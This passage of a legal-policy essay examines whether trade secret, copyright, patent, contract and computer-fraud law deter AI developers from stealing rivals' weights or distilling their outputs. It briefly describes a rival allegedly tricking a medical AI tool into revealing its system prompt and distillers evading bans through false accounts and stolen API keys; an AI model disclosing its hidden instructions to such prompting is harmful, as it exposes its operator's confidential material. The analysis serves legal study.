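A court can't take more from a company than the company has, so the loss, L, is limited. But the gain, G, has no obvious limit if managers believe that whoever builds the most capable AI first will dominate the industry for good. L is also smaller for a company that expects to go bankrupt without the stolen model, because a ruinous judgment would cost it little more than it already expects to lose, however large its assets are today.

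Slow litigation weakens the deterrent further. Levandowski downloaded Waymo's files 26 months before Uber settled, and authors waited more than five years from Anthropic's first downloads to the final approval of their settlement. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the leading models, so a thief could use up most of a stolen model's advantage before a case ended.

Courts can act faster than that, though. Eleven weeks after Waymo sued, Alsup ordered Uber to do everything in its power to stop Levandowski and others from using the files, and to have them returned by the end of that month. Waymo had taken longer to bring the case, with about ten months to discover the downloads and a few more to file. An AI developer that noticed a theft quickly might get an order in time to matter.

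It's also unclear how often theft would win a race. Stolen weights let the thief catch up with the victim, who still has the model and the people who made it. To get ahead, the thief would need better methods, more chips or more customers. The argument is strongest for a model that speeds up AI research, and for managers who care more about winning than about avoiding prison.

There is very little evidence that any developer thinks like this about a rival's model. Anthropic pirated books to avoid trouble and expense, not to escape defeat. Frontier models have only recently become useful for AI research, so past behaviour may not be much of a guide, and the argument has to rely mostly on logic.

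### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Defenders of the deterrent reply that none of these cases shows a respectable firm ordering someone to copy a rival's weights. Anthropic and Meta took books, Levandowski took files about self-driving cars, and O'Brien allegedly passed on business information. Weights are different because a company that has a rival's weights can't claim that it remembered them or found them on a public website.

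The reply is correct, but it considerably weakens the case for the deterrent. Uber and Meta both had investors, customers and well-known managers, yet Uber hired Levandowski and Meta used shadow libraries. Anyone defending the deterrent therefore has to rely on how plainly illegal it is to copy weights, as well as on how much the company could lose. That may be enough to protect weights, but it protects algorithmic insights much less, because a new recruit can remember them without copying a file.

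The two views part on these questions:

- Does the law protect a model's weights? Any serious gap would give a company the kind of excuse that Anthropic and Meta had for training on books.
- Is training on a rival's outputs theft? If it is, companies may already be stealing from each other on a large scale. If it isn't, they have a lawful substitute for stealing weights.
- Could a victim detect a theft and prove it? Waymo had records of the downloads and still struggled to trace its secrets into Uber's products.
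- Do the penalties outweigh what a stolen model is worth? The answer may differ for the company, for the employee who copies the file, and for a company that expects to lose the race.
- Does stricter law change what companies do? It can't deter people who are confident that nobody will catch them, and it may also discourage lawful hiring.
- How much does protection differ between countries? A deterrent that works on domestic firms is worth less to a developer whose main competitors are beyond the reach of its courts.

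## Does the law protect a model's weights?

Anthropic and Meta had a respectable argument that the law allowed them to train models on pirated books. A company that copied a rival's weights would have very little basis for a similar argument under trade secret law, as long as the weights were secret. It would have a much stronger argument under copyright and patent law, which probably don't protect weights at all. A developer whose weights leak may therefore lose its only strong claim.

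All of this is partly prediction. In *AI shockwave to come in trade secret disputes* (March 2026), the law firm DLA Piper wrote that courts had yet to address whether AI models can be trade secrets, and it expected disputes about weights in particular.

### Weights as a trade secret

Weights easily meet the Defend Trade Secrets Act's requirement that information be valuable because it is secret. The federal definition referred to what "the public" knew until 2016, when Congress changed this to people who could profit from the information, according to the notes in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). It doesn't matter that most people would have no use for a terabyte of numbers, because another AI company could use them to sell the same answers without paying for the training.

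A competitor also can't realistically work out the weights by lawful means. Training involves a lot of randomness, so a company that independently used the same data and methods would end up with different weights. Querying the model doesn't reveal them either. Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* cites 2016 work in which Florian Tramèr and colleagues reconstructed models by sending them enough queries, but those models were tiny by today's standards. Distillation produces a model that behaves like the original but has different weights.

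DLA Piper expects companies accused of theft to show that an AI model can piece a secret together from patents, publications and product data, and to argue that the secret was therefore easy to discover. This argument could seriously weaken protection for algorithmic insights, some of which fit in a sentence, but it is hard to see how anyone could work out trillions of weights that way.

The owner's protective measures must be reasonable, but they needn't stop every thief. Dean's estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't reliably keep out industrial spies wouldn't defeat a trade secret claim by itself. A developer could cite the security of the servers that hold the weights, its limits on who can access them, and the confidentiality agreements that staff sign. It would have more trouble if it had let hundreds of employees copy the weights to their laptops.

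Letting a cloud supplier store the weights shouldn't end their protection as a trade secret, because owners can share a secret quite widely if the recipients promise to keep it. The film industry did this with the system that scrambles DVDs to prevent copying. Every manufacturer of DVD players needed to know how it worked, so an industry body, the DVD Copy Control Association, licensed it to them on condition that they keep it confidential. A trial court found these efforts to protect the secret reasonable, according to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004).

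Finally, the taker must have had reason to know of the wrongdoing, as any company would if a job applicant arrived with a frontier model on a portable drive. This test applies whenever the company acquires, uses or discloses the secret, so a company that obtained the file innocently can become liable later if it uses or discloses it. A letter from the owner explaining the theft would probably give the company reason to know.

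### Why selling access keeps the secret

Customers use a model's weights without receiving them. They send a question to a data centre, where a server runs it through the weights and returns the answer. The developer may sell millions of answers a day this way, but doing so almost certainly doesn't disclose the weights. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, gave the reason in *NEXT Payment Solutions, Inc. v. CLEAResult Consulting, Inc.*, a case about appointment software decided on 13 January 2026.

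CLEAResult, which runs energy-efficiency programmes for utilities, hired NEXT in 2014 to build a tool for booking home visits. In 2017 CLEAResult bought a company that had its own software and decided to switch to that. Without telling NEXT, CLEAResult's developers studied the screens of NEXT's tool and gave the new software the same functions. They never had access to the tool's source code or processing engine. NEXT sued for trade secret theft. When asked to identify its secrets, NEXT listed 34 parts of the program and five combinations of them, with descriptions such as "manages the inventory of appointments".

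The judges ruled against NEXT because it had described what its software did but not how it did it. The trial judge had compared its claim to accusing someone of stealing an apple pie recipe without identifying the recipe. Any user can see what a program does, so that can't be a secret, even if some of the screens were visible only to CLEAResult's staff and the functions might have been new and valuable. The staff had signed confidentiality agreements, but the judges thought this relevant only to whether they had misused a secret, not to whether there was one. The most likely secrets were the source code, rules and algorithms, and NEXT had produced no evidence of any.

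A model's weights are a large part of how the software works, while its answers are what the software does. A developer could also identify its secret much more precisely than NEXT did, by giving the court the file of weights. The developer couldn't claim the model's abilities as a secret, since any customer can find out whether the model writes good code.

A trade secret claim over weights probably doesn't fail just because nobody, including the developer, can fully explain how they produce a particular answer. The judges wanted NEXT to name something specific enough to distinguish from common knowledge, and a file of numbers is very specific. They also declined to require source code or algorithms in every case. They cited an older case in which a company's way of combining several generic programs was a secret because competitors couldn't readily duplicate it.

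The ruling binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, and many leading AI developers are in California. But the Seventh Circuit relied in part on *Silvaco v. Intel*, a 2010 California decision that made much the same distinction.

### What happens when weights get out

A developer that publishes its weights gives up trade secret protection for them. Moonshot, for example, can't claim that the weights of Kimi K3 are secret, because anyone can download them. A licence can restrict how people use the weights, but it can't make them secret again. In *Arkeyo LLC v. Saggezza Inc.*, a software case, the Seventh Circuit rejected a trade secret claim partly because the owner had disclosed its program publicly, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center.

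An owner can also lose a secret through someone else's wrongdoing, as the DVD association did. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which could unscramble DVDs, appeared on the internet. The association believed that the program's author had reverse-engineered a licensed manufacturer's software in breach of the licence. Within about a month, online magazines were telling readers they could download DeCSS for free. The film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters demanding its removal, and about 25 websites complied.

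By the time the association sued, 82 days after the first posting, at least 118 web pages in 11 US states and 11 countries had displayed the program or linked to it. The lawsuit led angry programmers to try to spread the code as widely as they could, and some printed parts of it on T-shirts.

The trial judge ordered Andrew Bunner and other people who had posted DeCSS to stop distributing it. The judge reasoned that thieves would otherwise have every incentive to put stolen secrets online as quickly and widely as possible. The California Court of Appeal reversed the order because there was no evidence that the information was still secret when Bunner posted it. If it was already public, he wasn't liable for republishing it, even if he knew that somebody had obtained it improperly.

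The court said a secret can survive being posted if the posting is so obscure or brief that competitors and others who could profit from the information don't generally learn of it. The court was applying California's trade secret statute, but the Seventh Circuit treats cases under such state laws as a guide to the federal act, because the state and federal laws follow the same model.

Leaked weights might stay secret longer than DeCSS did. A file the size of Kimi K3 takes hours to download on a fast connection, and few people have the chips to run it. But because so few companies could profit from the file, a dozen downloads might be enough to make the weights generally known among them. When Meta's Llama model leaked in March 2023, the company sent takedown notices to websites that hosted it. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest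 the notices.

In a law review article, Rowe (2007) proposed a way to preserve some trade secrets after they appear online. Protection would depend on how quickly the owner acted, how far the information had spread and whether the recipient had reason to know it was a trade secret. This could help a developer against competitors who knew where a leaked file came from. Under the reasoning in Bunner's case, their knowledge wouldn't matter once the file was public.

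### Who, if anyone, is the author of the weights?

Copyright doesn't depend on secrecy, so if it covered a model's weights, the developer could pursue anyone who copied them, however widely they had spread. Meta's takedown notices over Llama relied on copyright for this reason.

Henderson and Lemley think that weights probably have no copyright, mainly because no human wrote them. A programmer chooses the words of a program, but nobody decides that a particular weight should be 0.1. People choose the data and the training method, and an automated process then sets billions of numbers. The US Copyright Office compares someone who prompts an image generator to a client who tells a commissioned artist what a picture should show but doesn't make it. Henderson and Lemley argue that people who train a model control the result at least as indirectly.

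They also argue that weights are functional. The Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, [or] method of operation" from protection, whatever form it takes. Weights are instructions for turning an input into an output, and people value them for how well they do this.

Developers can answer both points by comparing weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Courts protect object code even though people can't read it and it exists only to make a machine do something. Henderson and Lemley reply that a person writes the program in a programming language, and another program mechanically translates it into object code. Copying the object code therefore copies something that a person wrote, while there is no human-written original behind the weights.

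A developer might instead claim the weights as a compilation, because copyright can protect a creative selection of material that other people own. But taking nearly everything available on the internet isn't a creative selection. Even if a carefully chosen dataset qualified, the developer would have to show that the weights resemble it closely enough to count as a version of it. AI companies would also be reluctant to make this claim, because it could help the authors who are suing them and arguing that models contain their books. Lemley has represented Anthropic and Meta in such cases, and his conclusions don't suit these former clients.

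The best counterargument is that engineers make the weights, using training software as a tool. They select and clean the data, write examples of good answers, design the architecture and decide what to reward. They may also train several versions and keep the one they like best. Courts have protected photographs since the nineteenth century, although photographers, like these engineers, don't set every detail by hand. If the engineers are authors, their employer would normally own the copyright.

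The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) gives this argument some support, even though the machine's owner lost. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal, pointing out that the Copyright Act refers to authors' lifespans, heirs and nationalities, none of which a machine has. But it added that people can own works they make with AI, as long as the author is a human being, such as "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence".

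Thaler also argued that he himself was the author because he had built and used the machine. The judges didn't decide this because he hadn't raised it properly with the Copyright Office. An AI developer would need to win much the same argument. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026 (Chauvet and Fisher, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Thaler v. Perlmutter*), so the question is still open.

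How much control an author needs is also in dispute. Friedmann describes a test by the law professor Shyamkrishna Balganesh, whose factors include whether a person had enough control over the creative process and whether their claim is out of proportion to their contribution. Engineers control how a model behaves much better than they control any given weight. A judge might therefore accept them as authors if he or she looked at the model's behaviour, but probably not if he or she looked at the weights.

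Even a court that accepted the engineers as authors would have to consider copyright's exclusion of functional elements. Most choices in training are attempts to make the model work better, and copyright doesn't protect a more effective method, however much skill went into it. *Shadow Derivatives*, a Texas Law Review essay, treats this exclusion as a deliberate policy that leaves useful knowledge open to competitors. Mainly for this reason, Henderson and Lemley seem more likely to be right about weights. Copyright may well protect the parts that people wrote of the programs that train and run the model.

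Authors have claimed that models contain their books, and researchers have extracted long passages of some books from language models, almost word for word. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, expect courts to decide that a model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract. US courts haven't yet ruled on this, and German and British courts have reached opposite results. If a set of weights contains a novel, the copyright in that part belongs to the novelist, so it gives the developer no rights against a thief. The novelist may have a claim against both the developer and the thief.

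### Patents on methods, not numbers

A patent would also remain valid after a leak, since the inventor has to publish the invention to get one. But US law doesn't allow patents on abstract ideas, including mathematical methods by themselves. Courts first consider whether a patent is aimed at an abstract idea. If it is, they look for an inventive concept that adds more than an instruction to apply the idea on a computer.

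The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals nationwide, applied this test to machine learning in April 2025. Recentive Analytics had sued Fox over four patents on using machine learning to schedule events and to produce network maps, which determine what a broadcaster shows in each area (Arnall Golden Gregory, *Federal Circuit Delivers Blow to AI-Based Patents in Precedential Decision*). The court found all four invalid because they applied generic machine learning to new kinds of data without improving the machine learning itself, according to Mintz's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025). The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that the court considered the models' repeated training and adjustment to new information inherent to machine learning.

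The decision doesn't rule out all AI patents. The judges accepted that machine learning "may lead to patent-eligible improvements in technology" (quoted in Winston & Strawn's *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*, 2025). A developer that invented a better architecture or a faster way of running a model might get a patent on it. The patent would cover the method and not the weights, but it could still help against someone who took the weights if running them meant using the method.

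### A stolen file and a later download

Suppose an employee of a frontier developer copies the weights of its model and gives them to a rival, company A, which sells access to the model. Some months later, the weights leak online from A's servers. Company B, which had nothing to do with the theft, downloads them.

The employee has broken a promise of secrecy and could go to prison. A is in almost as much trouble, because it had reason to know that one person couldn't lawfully hand over a finished frontier model. It therefore misappropriated a trade secret when it accepted the file, and again when it ran the model for customers. A's sales didn't end the secrecy of the weights, since customers saw only the model's answers. The leak may have ended it, but that doesn't excuse what A did before the leak. It's less clear whether A is also liable for the leak itself. The act forbids disclosing a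 secret without consent, but the definition leaves open whether careless storage counts as disclosure.

A copyright claim against A over the weights would probably fail, for the reasons Henderson and Lemley give. If the employee also gave A the developer's software, A has probably infringed the copyright in that software. A could also infringe any patent that covers how the model runs, even if it did not know about the patent.

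Whether B is liable under trade secret law depends on when it downloaded the file and what it had reason to know.

| | B has reason to know of the theft | B has no reason to know of it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights are still secret | Liable for acquiring them and for any use | Not liable at first, but liable for use after it learns of the theft |
| The weights are generally known | Probably not liable | Not liable |

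If B took the file from an obscure forum an hour after the leak, and the file carried the developer's name, B would probably be liable. If B waited until dozens of websites had copies, it probably wouldn't be, even if every newspaper had reported the theft. The law is unsettled between these extremes, because no court has decided how many companies must have a set of weights before they become generally known. It's also unclear whether B would be liable if it downloaded the file while it was secret and built a product on it after it became public.

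If the weights were still secret, the act's wording would require an innocent B to stop using them once it knew about the theft, even if it had already spent money on them. The act has an exception for people who have already changed their position, but it applies only to secrets learned by accident or mistake. A separate part of the definition covers secrets that come from a thief, and it contains no such exception.

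B's other risks don't depend on secrecy or on what it knew. If a court did recognise a copyright in weights, B would have infringed it by downloading the file. Running the model would also infringe any valid patent on how it works. B never accepted the developer's terms of use, so it hasn't broken a contract, but authors could bring claims against it. Lemley and Cooper point out that if a model contains copies of books, anyone who downloads it makes new copies of them, though fair use might excuse this.

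A firm that would never buy weights from a rival's employee might therefore be able to obtain them lawfully after a leak. It would gain much less from them by then, because its competitors could download the same file.

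## Is training on a rival's outputs theft?

A company can learn from a rival's model without a leak by opening an account and asking the model questions. Training one model on another's answers, called distillation, is the hardest case for the claim that domestic firms don't steal from each other. If distillation is theft, the deterrent has already failed, because at least one American developer has distilled another's model, and its founder told a court that AI companies generally do this.

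Under US law, a company that distils a rival's model through accounts in its own name has probably broken a contract but probably hasn't stolen anything, and a court might refuse to enforce the contract. A company that uses false accounts to get around a ban takes a much bigger risk.

### What developers have admitted and alleged

On 30 April 2026, Elon Musk admitted in a California court that his AI company, xAI, had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). OpenAI's lawyer had asked him about xAI during his lawsuit against OpenAI over its shift from a non-profit to a profit-making business. TechRound, citing the *New York Times* and Reuters, quotes Musk as saying "Generally A.I. companies distill other A.I. companies" and, later, "It is standard practice to use other AIs to validate your AI."

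The admission about xAI is strong evidence, since Musk had nothing obvious to gain by making it. His remark about other companies is weaker evidence, because it made xAI look no worse than anyone else, and "validating" a model may only mean checking its answers against another model's. But you would expect law and reputation to restrain xAI, since it has investors, customers and a famous founder, and OpenAI could sue it in California.

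Google faced an earlier allegation. According to Henderson and Lemley's *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a 2023 news report claimed that a prominent researcher had left the company because it was training on text from OpenAI's GPT-4. Google denied it, and the researcher soon went back.

The most detailed account of distillation, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), concerns Chinese companies. It divides the 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as follows.

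| Developer | Exchanges | Share of total | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 1% | Step-by-step reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | About 21% | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | About 79% | Coding and use of software tools |

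Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the three companies went through resellers that ran networks of false accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

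Each account averaged only about 700 exchanges, a number a busy programmer could easily reach. The requests stood out because so many accounts asked for similar things and because the people behind them had lied about who they were.

In September Anthropic made larger accusations, naming seven Chinese developers and attributing 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, about nine times as many as in the whole February report. According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), the seven had used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys (the codes that identify a paying customer's software). At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

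These reports come from the accusers and probably give a lopsided picture of who distils whom. A Chinese company has to use false accounts to reach Claude, and those can be exposed, while an American company can usually just sign up. The public learned about xAI's distillation only because a lawyer happened to ask.

It isn't clear how much distillation helps. Anthropic thinks that the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on it, a view that suits its commercial interests. Toner considered it unlikely to be the main reason that they keep up. Sokhansanj pointed out that DeepSeek, which had by far the fewest exchanges of the three, is one of China's strongest developers. However, a few thousand well-chosen exchanges might help more than millions of routine ones. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, attributed the efficiency of DeepSeek's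 R1 model mainly to a change in its reinforcement learning.

### Are a model's answers a secret?

A distiller's use of false accounts would help a developer show improper means, but lying to obtain something doesn't make it a secret. Sokhansanj's objection that anyone with an account can get ordinary answers resembles the Seventh Circuit's reasoning about the visible functions of NEXT's appointment software.

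The most helpful precedent for developers is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*. Compulife had a database of life insurance premiums, and anyone could look up individual quotes on its website. A competitor used a program to collect millions of them. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed Compulife's trade secret claim to continue even though each quote was public. It reasoned that letting people look up as many quotes as they can by hand doesn't amount to letting a robot take a large part of the database. OpenAI or Anthropic could similarly argue that selling answers to customers who need them doesn't amount to letting a competitor collect millions of answers to copy its model.

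Sokhansanj thinks the case doesn't apply to distillation, because it involved a proprietary database and allegations that the defendants had copied software code. That seems right for a model's weights, since enough quotes can reconstruct the database they came from, but no number of answers can reconstruct the weights.

Training data is a closer fit, and Toner saw a possible claim here. Developers now train models partly on answers that other models have written, and they keep these collections private. A rival that asked the right questions might build a similar collection. But it would have produced its own set of answers rather than copying the developer's, so a court would have to decide whether a close substitute counts as the secret.

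A claim would be stronger if the rival had obtained something that the developer hides from customers. Many models reason at length before they answer, and a developer may not show all of this reasoning. Sokhansanj accepts that the analysis would change if distillers had access to the complete hidden reasoning, or to the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next piece of text. In July 2026, Sokhansanj saw no evidence that they had either.

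According to Anthropic, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and ClawBeat reports that Alibaba's operation also sought it. DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out. This produces useful training material, but it is a new explanation that may not match Claude's hidden reasoning. If a rival did recover the original reasoning, the developer could argue that the rival had taken how the software works and not merely what it does.

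*OpenEvidence v. Pathway* concerned a system prompt, the hidden instructions that guide a model's replies. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, an American company with an AI search tool for doctors, sued a Canadian competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that Pathway had posed as a health professional to get access and then tricked the tool into revealing its system prompt. Sokhansanj appears to be referring to this case when he mentions a recent trade secret claim over jailbreaking (using prompts to get past a model's restrictions). Observers thought the claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before a judge could rule on it. A system prompt is more likely to qualify as a trade secret than an ordinary answer, but if a few clever questions are enough to reveal it, a judge might doubt that the owner took reasonable measures to protect it.

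The rival could also argue that training on the outputs was reverse engineering, which the law allows. Henderson and Lemley aren't sure that distillation counts, because it imitates a model without revealing how the model works. They see a closer match in 2024 work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who calculated the exact values of certain parts of a closed commercial model from its outputs. Developers' terms often forbid reverse engineering, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that standard website terms can make a lawful way of learning a secret unlawful.

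### Can a developer enforce its terms?

OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use outputs to build competing models, and xAI used outputs to help build one. Breach of contract therefore looks like the easiest claim, but Henderson and Lemley doubt that developers could enforce such terms.

A company suing over a breach of its terms must first show that the customer agreed to them, which is fairly easy. US courts enforce terms if the customer had to tick a box accepting them, but generally not if the terms were merely somewhere on the site. Anthropic requires customers to accept its terms when they create a Claude account. ChatGPT displays a link to its terms on the opening screen, which courts treat as an intermediate case. Customers who never log in may not be bound by the terms. In 2024 a judge rejected Meta's contract claim against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, because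 Bright Data could reach the public pages of Facebook and Instagram without an account.

Copyright law is a more serious obstacle. Contracts come under state law, and federal law prevails where the two conflict. The Copyright Act also forbids states to create rights equivalent to copyright, even over material that copyright leaves unprotected. Most AI outputs have no copyright because no human wrote them. Henderson and Lemley argue that a contractual ban on using them to train competing models therefore amounts to a private copyright in material that Congress left free for everyone.

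Courts disagree about whether copyright law overrides claims for breach of contract. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) the Seventh Circuit held that a contract isn't equivalent to copyright because it binds only the people who made it, and many courts have followed that ruling. The Second Circuit took the opposite view in 2022, when Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of taking its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the copyright in the songs, and the court held that its contract claim was effectively a copyright claim. Henderson and Lemley think distillation is almost exactly the same situation.

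Judge Alsup, who also heard Waymo's case against Uber and the authors' case against Anthropic, took the argument further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). X, the social media company, had sued Bright Data for collecting and selling X users' public posts. Alsup ruled that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system". X had only a licence from its users, which gave it no right to stop others from copying their posts. He reasoned that enforcing X's terms of service would take away other people's right to fair use and restrict access to material that Congress had left open.

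Each objection could apply to an AI developer's terms. Developers tell customers that the customers own whatever rights exist in the outputs. They rely on fair use when they train on other people's work, yet want to stop competitors from training on outputs that are mostly not copyrightable. Alsup's approach also avoids several Ninth Circuit decisions that rejected the older form of the argument, according to *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, on Eric Goldman's blog. The Ninth Circuit hears federal appeals from California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

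A newer ruling from the same district court favours developers. Reddit sued Anthropic for training Claude on Reddit users' posts, and Anthropic argued that Reddit's contract claims were really copyright claims. In March 2026 Judge Trina Thompson disagreed and sent the case back to a state court, according to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026). She found that Reddit's ban on commercial scraping created duties that copyright doesn't. Reddit had also alleged that Anthropic got past technical barriers and misrepresented whether it was complying.

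Neither ruling binds other judges, and Thompson's decided only which court should hear the case. Together they suggest that a developer would do better to complain about deception than about competition. Anthropic is in an awkward position because a company accused of distilling Claude would want to use the same argument that Anthropic made against Reddit.

Competition law could be a further obstacle. Courts are suspicious of agreements between competitors not to compete. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds*, a court refused to enforce the copyright in a program whose licence barred the customer from writing rival software for 99 years. A developer could reply that its customers remain free to compete as long as they don't use its outputs. The distinction is fair, but it becomes less useful as AI-written text spreads through everyone's training data.

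Even a developer that won its case might recover little in damages. It would have to show what it had lost, and the customer has usually already paid for the answers. OpenAI would need to prove how much of xAI's business came from OpenAI's outputs rather than from xAI's own chips, data and staff. Henderson and Lemley also note that developers generally let customers share outputs. If a customer publishes a large collection of them and a rival trains on it, perhaps neither has breached a contract.

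### Why false accounts matter more than broken terms

Under the Supreme Court's reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren*, a distiller with an ordinary account probably doesn't violate the Act, because it uses only the access it was given. Henderson and Lemley say the same of a customer who uses a clever prompt to get an answer the model is supposed to refuse. So if OpenAI willingly sold xAI the accounts it used, xAI almost certainly committed no computer crime.

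Sokhansanj thinks, however, that a company that has been told to stay out could violate the act by returning through false accounts, false credentials or a reseller, and cites *United States v. Cuomo*. The defendants in that case used a public state website but entered other people's credentials to reach protected records. The Second Circuit upheld their convictions.

The comparison is imperfect because Cuomo's records were private, while Claude's answers are for sale. It fits best where distillers use stolen API keys, as Anthropic alleges, because they are then posing as real customers. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) is a closer case where the customers are made up. The Ninth Circuit held that a company broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by continuing to use Facebook after Facebook told it in writing to stop.

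A company might hope to avoid liability by having a reseller query the rival's model. It could cite the Ninth Circuit's August 2026 ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerned an AI web browser that shops for its users. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), the court held that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" Amazon's website. But that case was about software that helps a person use a website, and it would take a much broader reading to excuse a company that pays someone else to get around a ban. The ruling might even hurt that company, since it attributes access to whoever is using the tool.

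These rules barely deter domestic firms. An American company can distil under its own name and wait to see whether the developer objects. If the developer closes its accounts, the company can stop or switch to another model. Suppose distillation is worth $100 million to the company and getting caught would cost it $1 million, mostly in finding another supplier. By the inequality used earlier, it can expect to profit unless its chance of getting caught is above 99%.

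Distillation may also make a worse act, stealing a model's weights, less likely, because a company that can learn from a rival's answers has less to gain from the theft. The effect is limited, though, since distillation can't reproduce a whole model.

### What developers do instead of suing

No AI developer is publicly known to have sued an American rival for distilling its models, and Musk's admission doesn't seem to have changed this. Henderson and Lemley found in 2025 that no developer had sued for money or an injunction over a breach of its terms of use, and that developers had only suspended some accounts. OpenEvidence's case comes closest, but it concerned a hidden prompt rather than training, and the defendant was a Canadian company.

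AI developers can easily afford to enforce their terms in court, but Henderson and Lemley think that they fear the consequences of a ruling. If a judge refused to enforce the terms, every competitor would know that it could ignore them. If a judge enforced them, websites could use the precedent against developers that had scraped their pages in breach of similar terms. Several companies reportedly scrape YouTube's videos in breach of its terms, and YouTube may also have held back from suing because its owner, Google, trains on other people's websites.

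A lawsuit would also let the rival's lawyers demand documents from the company that sued and question its staff under oath. Semafor wrote that Musk's trial was a reminder of why technology companies tend not to sue each other. If Musk is right that most developers distil, few of them would want to be asked under oath whether they do.

Developers have mostly relied on controlling access to their models. After finding the three campaigns, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational, start-up and security research accounts, which distillers had exploited most often. It built systems to spot suspicious patterns and shared what it found with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are reportedly working together against distillation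 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to NeuronFeed's *Elon Musk admits xAI trained Grok using OpenAI models*.

These measures don't depend on a court, but they can hurt innocent customers. Toner warned the senators that attempts to restrict distillation would probably flag legitimate activity as well. Competing developers that jointly decide whom to cut off may also break antitrust law. Sokhansanj suggests official guidance that would allow them to share information about fraud. An existing exemption covers information about cybersecurity, but Congress had extended it only until 30 September 2026.

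### Should the law go further?

Frontier models cost a great deal to build, and according to Anthropic, a distiller can acquire their abilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. Developers can make the usual argument for intellectual property, that if rivals can do this freely, developers have less reason to invest, or may keep their best models to themselves.

AI companies have so far invested enormous sums without a right to stop others from learning from their models. Sokhansanj points out that these companies themselves trained on other people's writing, used open-source software and published research, and improve their models with their users' data. Such a right would strengthen the few companies that already have the most chips and customers.

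Fedasiuk and Sokhansanj both want the government to punish fraud and leave ordinary distillation alone. Fedasiuk writes that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, because any customer can turn a model's outputs into training data, and that it would protect two or three leading developers while harming everyone else. They disagree about which law the fraud breaks. Fedasiuk calls it the extraction of trade secrets and thinks existing law can deal with it, including through sanctions on Chinese developers. Sokhansanj thinks trade secret law doesn't fit and would rather use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against false accounts.

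The choice matters for American companies even if the government intends to target only Chinese ones. Sokhansanj warns that once officials define distillation as trade secret theft in criminal and sanctions cases, the definition will spread to private lawsuits. OpenAI could then use it against xAI or a university laboratory. A rule about false accounts would affect xAI or the laboratory only if they lied to get access. Sokhansanj's proposal therefore seems better for domestic purposes, although Fedasiuk's might do as little harm if courts applied it only to fraud.

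Toner was less concerned with the legal label than with which threats to prioritize. A developer that concentrates on distillation might neglect hackers and disloyal staff, who can take the weights themselves. She preferred measures that help against several threats, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse. Sokhansanj also wanted the government to study how much distillation contributes before taking stronger action.

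Makers of open models have more at stake than most, because many train on outputs from larger models. Sokhansanj noted that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. The table shows how each approach would likely affect makers of open models and an American rival that distils openly.

| Approach | American rival using its own accounts | Maker of open models |
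|---|---|---|
| Treat mass extraction as trade secret theft (Fedasiuk) | Safe if courts require fraud; open to lawsuits if they accept that ordinary answers can be secret | The same, plus a risk from using data that it has reason to know someone else extracted improperly |
| Pursue false accounts and evasion of bans (Sokhansanj) | No change unless it returns in disguise after losing its accounts | Could still train on outputs that others have published |
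| Create new rights in outputs (Sokhansanj opposes this) | Would need a licence to distil | Might need a licence even for outputs found online |
| Refuse to enforce terms against competitors (Henderson and Lemley) | Free to distil until the developer closes its accounts | Free to distil, and easier to defend if a developer complains |
| Share intelligence and monitor misuse (Toner) | More checks on heavy use, some of them mistaken | The same, with fewer resources to contest a closed account |

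Makers of open models would find new rights in outputs particularly hard to respect. Henderson and Lemley note that data workers and members of the public already put AI-written text into datasets without saying so. A small developer could train on such a dataset without knowing it contained a competitor's outputs, and would have no practical way to find and remove them all.

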